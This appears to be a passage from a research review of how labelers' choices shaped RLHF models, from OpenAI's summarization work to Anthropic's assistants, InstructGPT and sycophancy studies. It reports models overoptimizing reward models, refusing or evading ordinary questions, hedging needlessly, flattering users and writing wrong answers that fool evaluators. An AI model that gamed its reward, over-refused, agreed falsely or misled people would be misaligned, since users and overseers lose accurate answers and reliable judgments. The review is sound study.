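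The last round of labeling did the most to keep the labels current. It included over 4,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 19 from its supervised model. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended at 18, so before it began training, labelers had already judged thousands of summaries from a policy that had moved about as far. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended at 14, but the RLHF summaries in the training labels all came from smaller policies.

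About 44% of all comparisons included a human-written summary, so labelers could have voted for paraphrases if the policies had started copying. The researchers say they had no systematic plan for the mix of comparisons and chose whatever seemed best at the time.

Labelers' standards can also drift during a project that runs for months. To watch for this, the researchers included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and the reference summaries in most batches, and found that how often labelers preferred each stayed about constant. This check could reveal a change in how labelers judged such pairs, but not a bias they had from the beginning or one that affected only their judgments of RLHF summaries.

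### Did labelers and researchers want the same thing?

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's about 70% of the time. The figure was 43% for a supervised model with ten times as many parameters as the smaller policy. When labelers rated summaries one at a time, they gave 7 out of 7 to 45% of the summaries from the larger policy, 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size, and 23% of the reference summaries.

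In 2019, labelers had also preferred the policies' summaries to the reference summaries, but the researchers had disagreed with them. This time the researchers could check the labelers' judgments more thoroughly. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other (77% ± 2% and 73% ± 4% of the time, respectively).

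These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because random choices agree 50% of the time with two options but 25% with four. It's fairer to compare how much of the gap the labelers closed between chance and the rate at which researchers agreed with each other. On Reddit in 2019, they closed 36% of the gap according to the paper's appendix, or 58% if the main text is right and the appendix swapped two rows. In 2020, they closed the whole gap.

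The researchers estimate that labelers agreed with them on 73% of the training labels. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement from 72% to 77% on comparisons with enough votes. Since voting strengthens a shared bias, the improvement suggests that much of the disagreement was individual noise. The researchers usually collected only one label per comparison anyway, to cover more summaries. Leaving out labelers with poor agreement didn't make the reward model more accurate.

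Agreement was lowest, at about 65%, on pairs of varied summaries from a single RLHF policy. Researchers agreed with each other at about the same rate on these pairs, so labelers don't seem to have diverged from researchers on the policies' own output, where a bias would have done the most damage. Ziegler and colleagues had no comparable figure for the summaries their policies learned to write.

High agreement means only that labelers had adopted the researchers' standard, as OpenAI had trained and selected them to do. That standard still involved choices, which the researchers illustrated with a hard comparison between two summaries. A bride-to-be had written that she was afraid of crying while trying on wedding dresses because her mother had left her, and that she was having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both worries but added that she had doubts about trying on dresses,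 which she hadn't said. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying and her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The instructions supported the majority's choice because they put essence above accuracy, whereas the 2019 instructions treated any invented content as a mark of a bad summary.

### How much the new policies copied

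Stiennon and colleagues measured copying using pairs of adjacent words, called bigrams. They found the longest series of bigrams that appears in the same order in the source and the summary, with gaps allowed, and divided its length by the number of bigrams in the summary. A summary that copies whole sentences scores close to 100%, but reusing names and common phrases also raises a paraphrase's score. These figures therefore can't be compared with the 2019 shares of copied sentences.

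| Summaries | Bigram overlap, Reddit | Bigram overlap, news |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 36.8% |
| Before fine-tuning, 6.7 billion | 61.4% | 76.2% |
| Supervised on Reddit, 1.3 billion | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| RLHF on Reddit, 1.3 billion | 53.3% | 64.8% |
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 48.9% | 56.9% |
| RLHF on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 46.0% | 51.2% |

After RLHF, the smaller policy copied slightly more than its supervised starting point, and the larger policy copied slightly less than its own. This fits the idea that weaker models copy because they can't paraphrase accurately, but one run of each size is only weak evidence.

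The researchers also tested whether labelers still preferred summaries that copied from the post. In pairs of summaries from the same model, they counted how often labelers chose the one that overlapped more with the post. For the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers did so 58% of the time and researchers 62%, a difference within the margin of error. Both groups slightly favored the summary with more overlap, perhaps because it was more often accurate. For the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, labelers chose it 53% of the time, close to chance. The summaries in most pairs differed only moderately in how much they copied, so the test doesn't show how labelers would react to a summary made entirely of copied sentences.

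### Copied sentences on Reddit and in news

In 2019, evaluators preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its reference summary 97% of the time. In 2020, labelers gave baselines made of copied sentences poor scores. In three examples OpenAI published, the first two sentences of the post got overall scores of 3, 1 and 2 out of 7. The reference summaries got 6, 6 and 7, and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries got 5, 7 and 7. In one of these posts, a woman wrote that her boyfriend was neglecting his studies and their relationship for a video game. Her first two sentences were only a greeting and a remark that a year of dating had been great. Labelers gave them 7 for accuracy and 1 for coverage.

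OpenAI had also changed the reference summaries by removing the shortest and the longest, but this filter probably explains little of the reversal. The researchers' own reward model scored the removed summaries a little over 0.5 points lower on average, which changes the odds of winning a comparison about 1.6-fold. If every reference summary in 2019 had been worse by that much, better ones would have lowered the baseline's win rate only from 97% to about 95%. Although this estimate assumes that the 2019 evaluators would have cared about the same differences, and the later baseline was also one sentence shorter, the most likely explanation is that people were judging Reddit summaries by a different standard.

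On news articles, however, labelers still preferred lead-3, giving it an average of 6.23 out of 7 against 5.54 for the reference summaries. Lead-3 also scored higher than every model tested, including T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model trained on news summaries. To find out whether labelers preferred lead-3 by mistake, the researchers reviewed a sample of 143 comparisons. In 20 of them, labelers had rated lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference summary. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 included information that the article didn't contain.

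Both faults arose because the reference summaries were highlights that news site editors had written for people who could see the headline, and the dataset didn't include headlines. Labelers had no way to know that a surprising fact was true. The researchers read the labelers' written explanations and concluded that the judgments were reasonable. Without the 20 cases, the gap of about 0.7 points would have shrunk by about 0.5. Lead-3 was also 50% longer than the reference summaries. The researchers estimated that at the same length it would have scored 5.68, only slightly above them.

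OpenAI had called the reference summaries accurate when it described the 2019 project, which made the labelers' preference for copied sentences look careless. On news, that preference now seems partly justified, because some reference summaries were faulty by any standard a labeler could apply. The faults can't explain all of it, since they account for a minority of comparisons and lead-3 had won 89% of the time in 2019. On Reddit, trained labelers rejected the kind of summary that the 2019 labelers had almost always chosen, so the case remains strong that the earlier group relied on a shortcut or on inadequate instructions.

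### Why no single change gets the credit

According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's post announcing the results, the project went further than earlier work by using larger models, collecting more feedback, monitoring agreement closely and giving labelers frequent feedback. The researchers didn't test these changes separately, and several of them could have prevented the copying.

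The low copying rates in 2020 are weak evidence that the labelers had improved, because the supervised starting point alone might have kept copying low. In 2019, the Reddit policy that started from a supervised model copied only 6% of its sentences, even though it learned from labelers who preferred copies.

The ratings of copied baselines are better evidence, because they don't depend on how a policy was trained. They suggest that labelers' judgments of Reddit summaries changed. But the instructions, pay, training, feedback and order of reading all changed at once, and labelers no longer had to respond within about half an hour. An experiment could have separated these effects by having untrained labelers judge the same pairs under the 2019 rules, and then training one reward model on each set of labels.

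The project also didn't repeat the training on news, where copying had been worst. The researchers trained on Reddit posts, mainly because simple copying already does so well on news, and they tested the policies on news articles without collecting any news labels for training. On news, their labelers gave lead-3 the highest score of all. A policy trained on those preferences might well have learned to copy again. The researchers agreed with the ratings, so it's unclear whether they would have called that a failure.

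### Longer summaries

The new policies wrote summaries near the top of the permitted length. To estimate how much this helped them, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula to their comparisons:

P(labeler prefers A to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + c · log(length of A / length of B))

Here q measures each policy's quality, c measures the effect of length, and σ is the same function as in the reward model's formula. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and gives an estimate of how the policies would compare at the same length. By this estimate, length explains about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's advantage over the supervised model, and the policy's win rate against the reference summaries falls by about five points, to roughly 65%.

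The formula corrects for length whether the extra words are padding or useful content. If labelers preferred longer summaries because they covered more of the post, the correction removes part of a real improvement. The researchers call the balance between brevity and coverage an arbitrary decision. Their instructions asked for concision but ranked it fifth of six. On pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, researchers chose the longer summary 55.5% of the time and labelers 54.4%, so there is no sign that labelers favored length more than the researchers did.

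The reward model leaned further toward length than the labelers did:

| Pairs of summaries from | Labelers chose the longer | 6.7-billion reward model scored the longer higher |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion, Reddit | 54.4% | 54.3% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion, Reddit | 56.9% | 60.3% |
| RLHF, 6.7 billion, Reddit | 55.8% | 59.8% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion, news | 62.4% | 64.7% |

The differences are small, and only the one in the second row clearly exceeds the margin of error. But training can amplify a small preference. At the researchers' penalty coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy magnifies score differences 20-fold.

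A test with edited summaries isolates the bias better. Labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other people compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. When the edit made the summary longer, people preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 89.2% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0% and doesn't explain the discrepancy.) The reward model thus underrated some improvements that people recognized, so the error was in its predictions rather than in the labelers' judgments.

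People's own preference for the edited version was also about 12 points lower when the edit had shortened it. They may have undervalued brevity, or cutting words may improve a summary less than adding a missing fact does. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Later work on other data hasn't resolved the question. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers built pairs of outputs of different quality, and in 99.3% of them the better output was also the longer one. People chose the better output 66.9% of the time. To separate length from quality, the researchers made new versions with the lengths reversed and collected 300 more judgments from 12 of the original annotators. The analysis still could not separate a bias toward length from differences in substance. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias from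 reward models but leaves open whether people's preferences should be independent of length. It notes that in tasks such as summarization, people often rate thorough answers above brief and vague ones.

### Training too hard against the reward model

The reward model worked well within the range of summaries that labelers had seen. On pairs from the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, it agreed with a labeler 62% of the time, while labelers agreed with each other 60% of the time. The researchers ran an overoptimization experiment to find out how far this reliability extended.

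The researchers stopped updating rm3, the third reward model, and trained several policies against it, each with a different KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. For each policy, the researchers could check how often labelers preferred its summaries against how often the reward model predicted they would.

With light training, both the predicted and actual shares of labelers who preferred the model's summaries rose. With more training, the predicted share kept rising, but the actual share fell behind and then declined. With the most training, policies with higher reward model scores wrote summaries that people liked less.

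OpenAI published example summaries from an overoptimized policy with a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model. For a 48-token summary, this means the policy typically gave each token it wrote about 180 times the probability that the supervised model would have given it. For the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, the ratio is about 1.5. The overoptimized summaries are full of misspellings, insults and stock phrases. Posts about a man who wanted to take up gymnastics, a broken fridge and a dishonest roommate were all summarized as stories in which a person "stubbornly" does something with negative effects, and most of these summaries end with a plea for help. The researchers observe that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

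The begging may have arisen because labelers reasonably liked summaries that kept a post's request for advice. More than half of the posts came from a forum about relationships, where people often ask for advice, and the instructions told labelers to check that a summary served the same purpose as the post. In a separate test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the added question 66% of the time, compared with about 25% for the larger model. rm3 was an earlier model, but it was trained on many of the same labels and may have had the same weakness.

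Labelers disliked these summaries on sight, unlike the copies in 2019, so the problem was that the reward model didn't match the labelers' preferences. A heavier penalty prevents this, and a new round of labels on the strange summaries would probably have corrected it. More labels of the ordinary kind would have helped slowly at best. The researchers found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

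### Whole books from labels on passages

A year later, OpenAI applied the method to a task whose final result labelers could not easily check. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 family models with up to 175 billion parameters to summarize entire novels. Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book, so the researchers divided the work. A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarized each one. The model then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

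Many of the labelers had worked on the Reddit project. They compared two summaries of a single passage, or of a group of earlier summaries, and judged them only against that input. Under a new rule, they had to decide which summary made better use of its length, for example when one was 100 tokens long and the other 200. Wu and colleagues report that length then had an insignificant effect on judged quality. This suggests that instructions can counter a preference for longer summaries, though the researchers didn't run the same task without the rule.

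To test the final summaries, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020, which the models couldn't have seen in training, and had two labelers read each one. The labelers gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7 and over 15% a 5. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the labelers' own. The labelers most often complained that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong person. Many summaries also missed the essence of the story, and a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The researchers add that the summaries often read like lists of events.

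Labelers who judged summaries of single passages could in principle reward such faults. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The model summarized this as a request for her hand in marriage, but the wider chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance. A labeler who saw only the passage might have accepted the error, though Wu and colleagues don't report that any did. They attribute the error to the missing context, which affected both the model and anyone judging its summary.

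"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" reports one habit that emerged in training. When the researchers started a new round of RLHF from the previous RLHF policy, the model came to favor summaries that began by naming someone who "reflects". They attribute this to a loss of variety during reinforcement learning, and they dealt with it by restarting each round from a supervised model. The paper doesn't say that labelers liked the phrase, and it traces no other defect to the labels. Readers complained about faults in the book summaries, but nobody compared those faults with the choices labelers had made on the passages, so the complaints don't show whether labelers had rewarded them.

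## Chat assistants that learned to refuse, hedge and agree, 2022 and 2023

Labelers can check a summary against its source, but a general-purpose assistant's replies often have no source to check and no agreed best answer. Its training therefore depends more on what labelers think a good reply is. Researchers have linked three unwanted behaviors in these assistants to labelers' choices: evading sensitive questions, hedging on simple ones, and agreeing with users who are wrong. They examined the labels most closely when studying agreement with users, and only suspected a link between labelers' choices and hedging.

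### Anthropic's weekly cycle

Bai and colleagues trained the assistant they described in April 2022 on choices that crowdworkers made during conversations. At each turn, the worker wrote a message and picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for any kind of help that text can provide and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the assistant into saying something harmful and picked the *more harmful* reply. Training then treated the other reply as the better one.

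In the first batch, labelers judged replies from a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to respond as if its prompt contained example conversations with a good assistant. For the second batch, the researchers used an early reward model to choose the best of several replies (usually 16) from the same model. Only the last batch included replies from models trained with RLHF.

| Replies written by | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
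|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Starting model, best of several | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF policies, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

The last batch took about five weeks. After each round, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and policy from scratch. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies more alike, so the researchers gave workers several versions of the policy at once to keep the data varied.

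Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on the first two batches alone. The resulting assistant also had more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a fairer comparison. They trained two policies with the same settings, one on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first batch and the other on about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that labels on better replies produce a better assistant, though the researchers think their workers probably improved during the project, so the later labels may also have been more careful.

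Even with fresh labels, the reward model predicted a larger improvement than workers' choices showed, partly because workers held whole conversations with each policy, while the predictions came from single replies added to conversations that other models had written.

The researchers collected no harmlessness comparisons in the weekly rounds, and about 95% of the ones they did have compared replies from the starting model. Harmlessness data collection was therefore nearly offline, and the weekly cycle couldn't correct how the policies refused.

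### Evasive answers

Earlier in the project, many models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues still saw traces of this in the final assistant. For example, when they asked it how to get rid of homeless people, it replied that it didn't understand the question.

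The researchers blame an imbalance in training. A policy can score well on harmful requests by learning to recognize them and reply "I can't answer that", which is much easier than learning to be helpful. When the researchers separated harmlessness scores from helpfulness scores, they found that the policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top end of the range in the labeled comparisons, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Its helpfulness scores were still well inside their range. The KL penalty did little to constrain the policy because its coefficient was only 0.001, and the researchers suspect they could have done without it.

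The harmlessness labels also gave the policy little chance to learn a better way to refuse. The researchers wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they nicknamed "hostage negotiation". But workers always continued from the more harmful reply, so conversations got worse as they went on. The policy could learn from the labels what to avoid, but not how to reply well at that point.

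The researchers partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They also planned to have workers pick the best reply to a harmful request, but this would need clearer instructions. In early attempts, workers who were trying to provoke harmful replies sometimes got confused and made mistakes when they had to pick the least harmful one.

The helpfulness labels may also have contributed to the advice to see a professional. According to the published instructions for that task, the assistant should be especially humble on important or sensitive questions and encourage the user to seek expert advice. One approved example, about introducing a new dog to a cat, ended by suggesting a vet or an animal trainer if serious problems came up. A worker who followed this guidance would have had reason to favor a reply that recommended a therapist.

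### Did crowdworkers reward evasion?

Eight months later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) says more bluntly in its introduction that Anthropic's earlier assistant was evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. A later passage says that asking workers for the more harmless reply "likely" produced many labels in favor of evasion, and a footnote adds that asking for the more *harmful* reply may also have been the cause. The passage and its footnote describe the labeling task in opposite ways, and the April paper agrees with the footnote.

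Either wording could have favored evasion. If one reply is a curt refusal and the other explains why the request is dangerous, neither is harmful. But a worker can find more to object to in the longer reply, and a worker looking only for harm has no reason to credit the explanation. A worker who saw no difference could mark a weak preference, but the researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preference. The labels could therefore have taught the reward model that refusing is better than complying without teaching it anything about how to refuse. If so, the mistake was in the researchers' question, which the workers answered as asked.

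The helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflicted. A reward model trained only on harmlessness comparisons predicted workers' helpfulness choices significantly worse than chance, and the reverse was also true. Some conflict is inevitable, since a good plan for robbing a bank is both helpful and harmful. The result doesn't show that workers preferred evasion to a well-explained refusal. Neither paper's explanation of the behavior includes data on how often workers faced that choice or which option they picked.

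The researchers came closer to a test in *Constitutional AI*, where they changed the instructions and told evaluators to prefer the more thoughtful and open of two similarly harmless replies. Under this rule, an assistant trained on the old labels got worse harmlessness ratings in the later stages of its training. But an automatic score of its replies' harmfulness kept improving, so it was probably losing ratings because it had become more evasive, as the researchers suspect. Its advantage over an assistant trained only to be helpful was also much smaller than in April.

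These results suggest that the instructions mattered, but other things had changed too. Anthropic had hired its earlier workers through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk but now used a company called Surge AI, and the underlying language models were newer. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the instructions by asking one group of workers to judge the same replies under both rules.

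To fix this, the researchers stopped using human labels for harm. First, they had a model criticize and rewrite its own harmful replies according to written principles, and trained a new model on the rewrites. Then they had a model compare pairs of the new model's replies, using one of 16 principles each time. One principle was to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. They trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these automatic comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. They described the chat model trained with this reward model as "virtually never evasive", but did not report how often it was evasive.

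This success doesn't prove that human labels caused the evasion. The new policy started from a model trained on rewritten replies that were already rarely evasive, while the comparison policy started from a plain language model. Either that first stage or the new harm labels could explain the difference. Training another policy on human harm labels collected under the new rule would have helped separate these explanations, but the researchers used the rule only for evaluation.

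The new policy also developed its own habit when the researchers trained it for too long. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly rejected the idea, then assured the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." No person had labeled replies for harm in this run, so a policy can evidently pick up stock responses to sensitive questions from too much training on a harmlessness score, whoever supplied the labels. This supports the April paper's emphasis on overoptimization. These were all research models from 2022, so they don't show how current products refuse.

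### Hedging in InstructGPT

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, sometimes hedged when answering simple questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that the result was impossible to predict accurately, listed the factors involved, and mentioned only at the end that the cannonball might obliterate the pumpkin. The researchers chose the question to illustrate this fault, but did not select the answer from several attempts.

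About 40 contractors supplied the labels by ranking four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. A reward model with six billion parameters learned from these comparisons. Supervised models had written most of the answers and RLHF policies the rest, so the labels were collected in batches.

The researchers had instructed labelers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning answers that acknowledge gaps in knowledge. They suspect that labelers therefore tended to favor hedged answers, and that the reward model learned to score such answers higher. They call this a partial explanation and don't back it with an experiment. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the exact effect of different instructions on labels and on the model's behavior needs more study.

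The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The researchers don't report how often InstructGPT hedged needlessly, or whether it did so more than the supervised model it started from. Evaluators filled in a dozen items about each answer, including whether it made things up, gave harmful advice or expressed an opinion, but none covered needless hedging. The researchers also don't report whether labelers ranked hedged answers above direct ones. If labelers did, comparing them with a second group who weren't given the instruction could have shown whether the instruction was responsible.

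InstructGPT may have learned to hedge for other reasons. Hedged answers tend to be long, so labelers could have rewarded them by preferring length, as in the summarization labels. Labelers also wrote the example answers that the supervised models learned to imitate. If they hedged in those, InstructGPT could have picked up the habit before it was trained against the reward model.

A related test is consistent with the researchers' suspicion. When they instructed the models to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative answers, while plain GPT-3 was worse at holding back. Because the prompt included an instruction to be cautious, the result doesn't explain why InstructGPT hedged in its answer about the pumpkin.

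Labelers don't always follow an instruction to value honesty. Anthropic told its helpfulness workers to be very suspicious of web links and never to reward made-up facts, yet Bai and colleagues found that workers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. Their reward model also scored a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance, though researchers had written both answers, so the answers may have been unlike anything in the model's training data. OpenAI's instruction to reward humility therefore doesn't prove that its labelers rewarded it, let alone that they rewarded it too much.

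If the instruction to reward humility worked, removing it might have led the model to make more things up. On tasks where answers should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues don't say how much of this improvement, if any, came from rewarding humility. To reduce the hedging, they proposed collecting labels on prompts that provoked it, which would let labelers mark down needless caution while still rewarding caution where the answer was uncertain.

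### Agreement with the user

In research on language models, *sycophancy* means telling users what matches their beliefs even when it isn't true. The behavior drew wide attention in 2025, after an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but researchers had already been studying its link to human labels. Labelers who are also the users may have a direct reason to reward it. In Anthropic's project, for instance, the person who chose between the two replies had just expressed a view in the chat.

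Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, began with the behavior itself. They tested five AI assistants on four varied tasks that called for free-form text, and all five were consistently sycophantic. They then looked for a cause in existing human preference data, using a regression to find out which properties of a reply went with being chosen. For comparisons between two replies, such a regression typically has the form

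P(labeler prefers A to B) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Each d represents one property, such as matching the user's views. It is 1 if only reply A has the property, −1 if only reply B has it, and 0 if both or neither have it. Its weight w measures how strongly the property predicts the labeler's choice when the other listed properties are equal. σ is the same function as in the reward model's formula.

Sharma and colleagues found that labelers were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Training can amplify even a small preference like this, as it can with a preference for longer summaries.

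The regression is better evidence about labelers than the studies of evasion and hedging because it uses their actual choices. It still shows only an association. Users are often right, so a reply that matches their views may also be accurate. Replies that agree may also be warmer or more relevant in ways that a list of properties doesn't capture.

A second test addresses the first of these problems. Sharma and colleagues compared correct replies with convincingly written sycophantic ones, and found that both people and reward models preferred the sycophantic reply "a non-negligible fraction of the time". Almost any developer would count choosing a false answer over a true one as a mistake. People's reasons for doing so are less clear. They might have chosen the false answer because it flattered a belief, or because it was persuasive and the error was hard to spot.

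The researchers also optimized a model's outputs against reward models to see what behavior this would produce. The outputs sometimes became less truthful and more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues later found a similarly mixed pattern in public reward models, which favored agreement on some questions and correction on others.

Sharma and colleagues measured a preference for sycophancy among people, a similar preference in reward models, and the effect of optimizing against those models. They did not measure how much of the sycophancy in the five assistants came from the labels used to train them, but they conclude that human preferences "likely" caused it "in part".

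### Later measurements of sycophancy

More recent work tests models at several stages of training, which gives a better idea of when the behavior begins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 published versions of models from five families. These included base models, which have learned only to predict text, versions after supervised training, versions after training on preferences, and final releases. They varied who made a false claim, how reliable that person was supposed to be, and how strongly the person made it. They also measured how firmly a model held its answer before the claim appeared, to distinguish a model that was unsure from one that gave way under pressure.

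They found two sycophantic behaviors with different origins. In one, the model dropped its answer when the user objected. Base models largely didn't do this, but every version with further training did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained versions dropped firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

This makes it plausible that developers' training teaches models to back down, but it doesn't show that labelers' comparisons are the cause. If some of the later versions had only supervised training, as the list of stages suggests, models can learn to back down before preference training, and the example answers they imitate would be a more likely source. Yao and colleagues also note that early measurements found sycophancy in models with no such training. Preference labels may strengthen an existing tendency, as the theory of RLHF would predict.

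A single rate of sycophancy may also combine several behaviors. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) sorted 948 situations involving social pressure into three proposed types of sycophancy. A program given only the model's text identified the type correctly 57.8% of the time, but the researchers could separate the types perfectly using the model's internal activity from its 14th layer onward. If the types are distinct, labelers might reward one and not the others, and a regression that treats agreement as one property would not detect this.

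*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, identifies five main ways of measuring sycophancy and finds that current research doesn't evaluate human perception. A test can show that a model changed its answer to match the user's, but not whether the user noticed or welcomed the change. Similarly, unless researchers ask labelers why they chose a sycophantic reply, they can't easily tell whether the labelers liked the agreement or believed the answer.

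## Question answering: wrong answers that convinced more evaluators

People may prefer a chat assistant's false reply to a true one because it flattered them or because it fooled them. Reading comprehension questions make it easier to study how people are fooled, because each has a known correct answer and most readers don't care which answer it is. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used such questions to compare how often people accepted a model's answers with how often the answers were right. After RLHF, the model was hardly any more accurate, but evaluators accepted many more of its wrong answers.

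Nobody labeled the policy's outputs during training. The researchers used two reward models trained on older labels. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments in an earlier study, and the other on the preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website. The evaluators who were fooled in this study judged the answers after training, so their mistakes did not affect the policy.

Wen and colleagues published the work at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. That December, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models never received the stories the questions were about, and that the policy received only their openings. When they fixed this and changed several other things, the policy learned to answer correctly.

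### Correctness, human judgment and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. *Correctness* (R*) is 1 if an output is right and 0 if it is wrong, and represents what the developers want. *Human judgment* (R_human) is 1 if a person, usually with limited time, accepts the output. The *training reward* (R_train) is the score that RLHF optimizes, which a reward model produced for these questions.

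Wen and colleagues expected R_train and R_human to rise while R* stayed the same. If people are persuaded by rhetoric, a reward model trained on their judgments may give it high scores too. A policy that learns to write rhetorically will then raise both R_train and R_human without becoming more correct. They call this *U-Sophistry*, where the U stands for "unintended".

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" contrasts unintended sophistry, or *U-Sophistry*, with *I-Sophistry*, in which researchers deliberately make a model misleading through its prompt, its training examples or a reward designed for the purpose. According to the paper, Sharma and colleagues' study of sycophancy came close to testing the unintended kind, but its experiments with people used a model that had been told to deceive them. The paper differs from earlier work in claiming that its own result was unintended,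 and the critics dispute that claim.

A high training reward alone does not show U-Sophistry, because a trick that works on a reward model may look absurd to a person, as OpenAI's overoptimized summaries of Reddit posts did. Wen and colleagues therefore ran a human study to test whether the trick also worked on people.

### Where the labels came from

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. Each question has four options, and three to five people working without a time limit had settled which one was correct. Wen and colleagues kept the correct option and the wrong option with the most votes. The policy had to choose between the two and write an argument for its choice, but only the choice counted toward correctness.

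The policy was Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta with seven billion parameters. The researchers first trained it to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate. They then ran RLHF twice, each time with a different reward model.

The *task-specific* reward model learned from 8,525 examples in which a labeler judged an answer and the argument for it. People or GPT-4 wrote the arguments, and the labelers had no time limit. The *general* reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons made on Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt, read replies from two models and pick the better one. Wen and colleagues included this reward model because developers widely use and trust human feedback from Chatbot Arena.

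Both sets of labels were further from the policy than those in OpenAI's 2019 offline run, because the labelers saw only text written by other models or by people. The 2019 labelers had at least judged the starting model's own outputs.

### The evaluators' task

The researchers hired 45 evaluators through Upwork. All were native English speakers with experience in reading and answering questions, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each judged 10 arguments for practice. The researchers then dropped those who were often wrong, especially those who simply agreed with the model, and kept 35.

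Evaluators saw the question, the two options, the policy's answer and argument, and the full passage. They had three minutes to rate the probability that the answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A rating above 50% counted as accepting the answer. Evaluators earned $3 for each correct judgment and $1.50 otherwise. They didn't know whether an answer came from the policy before or after RLHF, and they never saw the same question twice.

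To finish an average passage in three minutes, an evaluator would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute, assuming a token is about three quarters of a word, and would have had no time left for the argument. Most people read a few hundred words a minute. Evaluators therefore had to search the passage for the relevant part or rely on the argument.

For each comparison, the researchers chose 250 questions: 100 that the starting and trained policies both answered correctly, 100 that both answered incorrectly, and 50 that only one answered correctly. They then weighted the judgments so that the overall figures reflected how often each situation occurred.

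Wen and colleagues measured evaluators' mistakes with two rates. The *error rate* is the share of all answers that evaluators misjudged, whether they accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that they accepted, calculated only from questions that both policies got wrong. The sampling method implies there were about 100 such questions. The paper's formulas for both rates refer to R_train, apparently by mistake, since the accompanying definitions describe human judgment.

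This restriction keeps the question, passage and claim the same for both policies, because two policies that are both wrong on a two-option question must have chosen the same option. Only the argument and the person judging it differ. Without the restriction, the false positive rate could have risen just because the trained policy made its mistakes on harder questions.

### What changed after RLHF

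| | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points |
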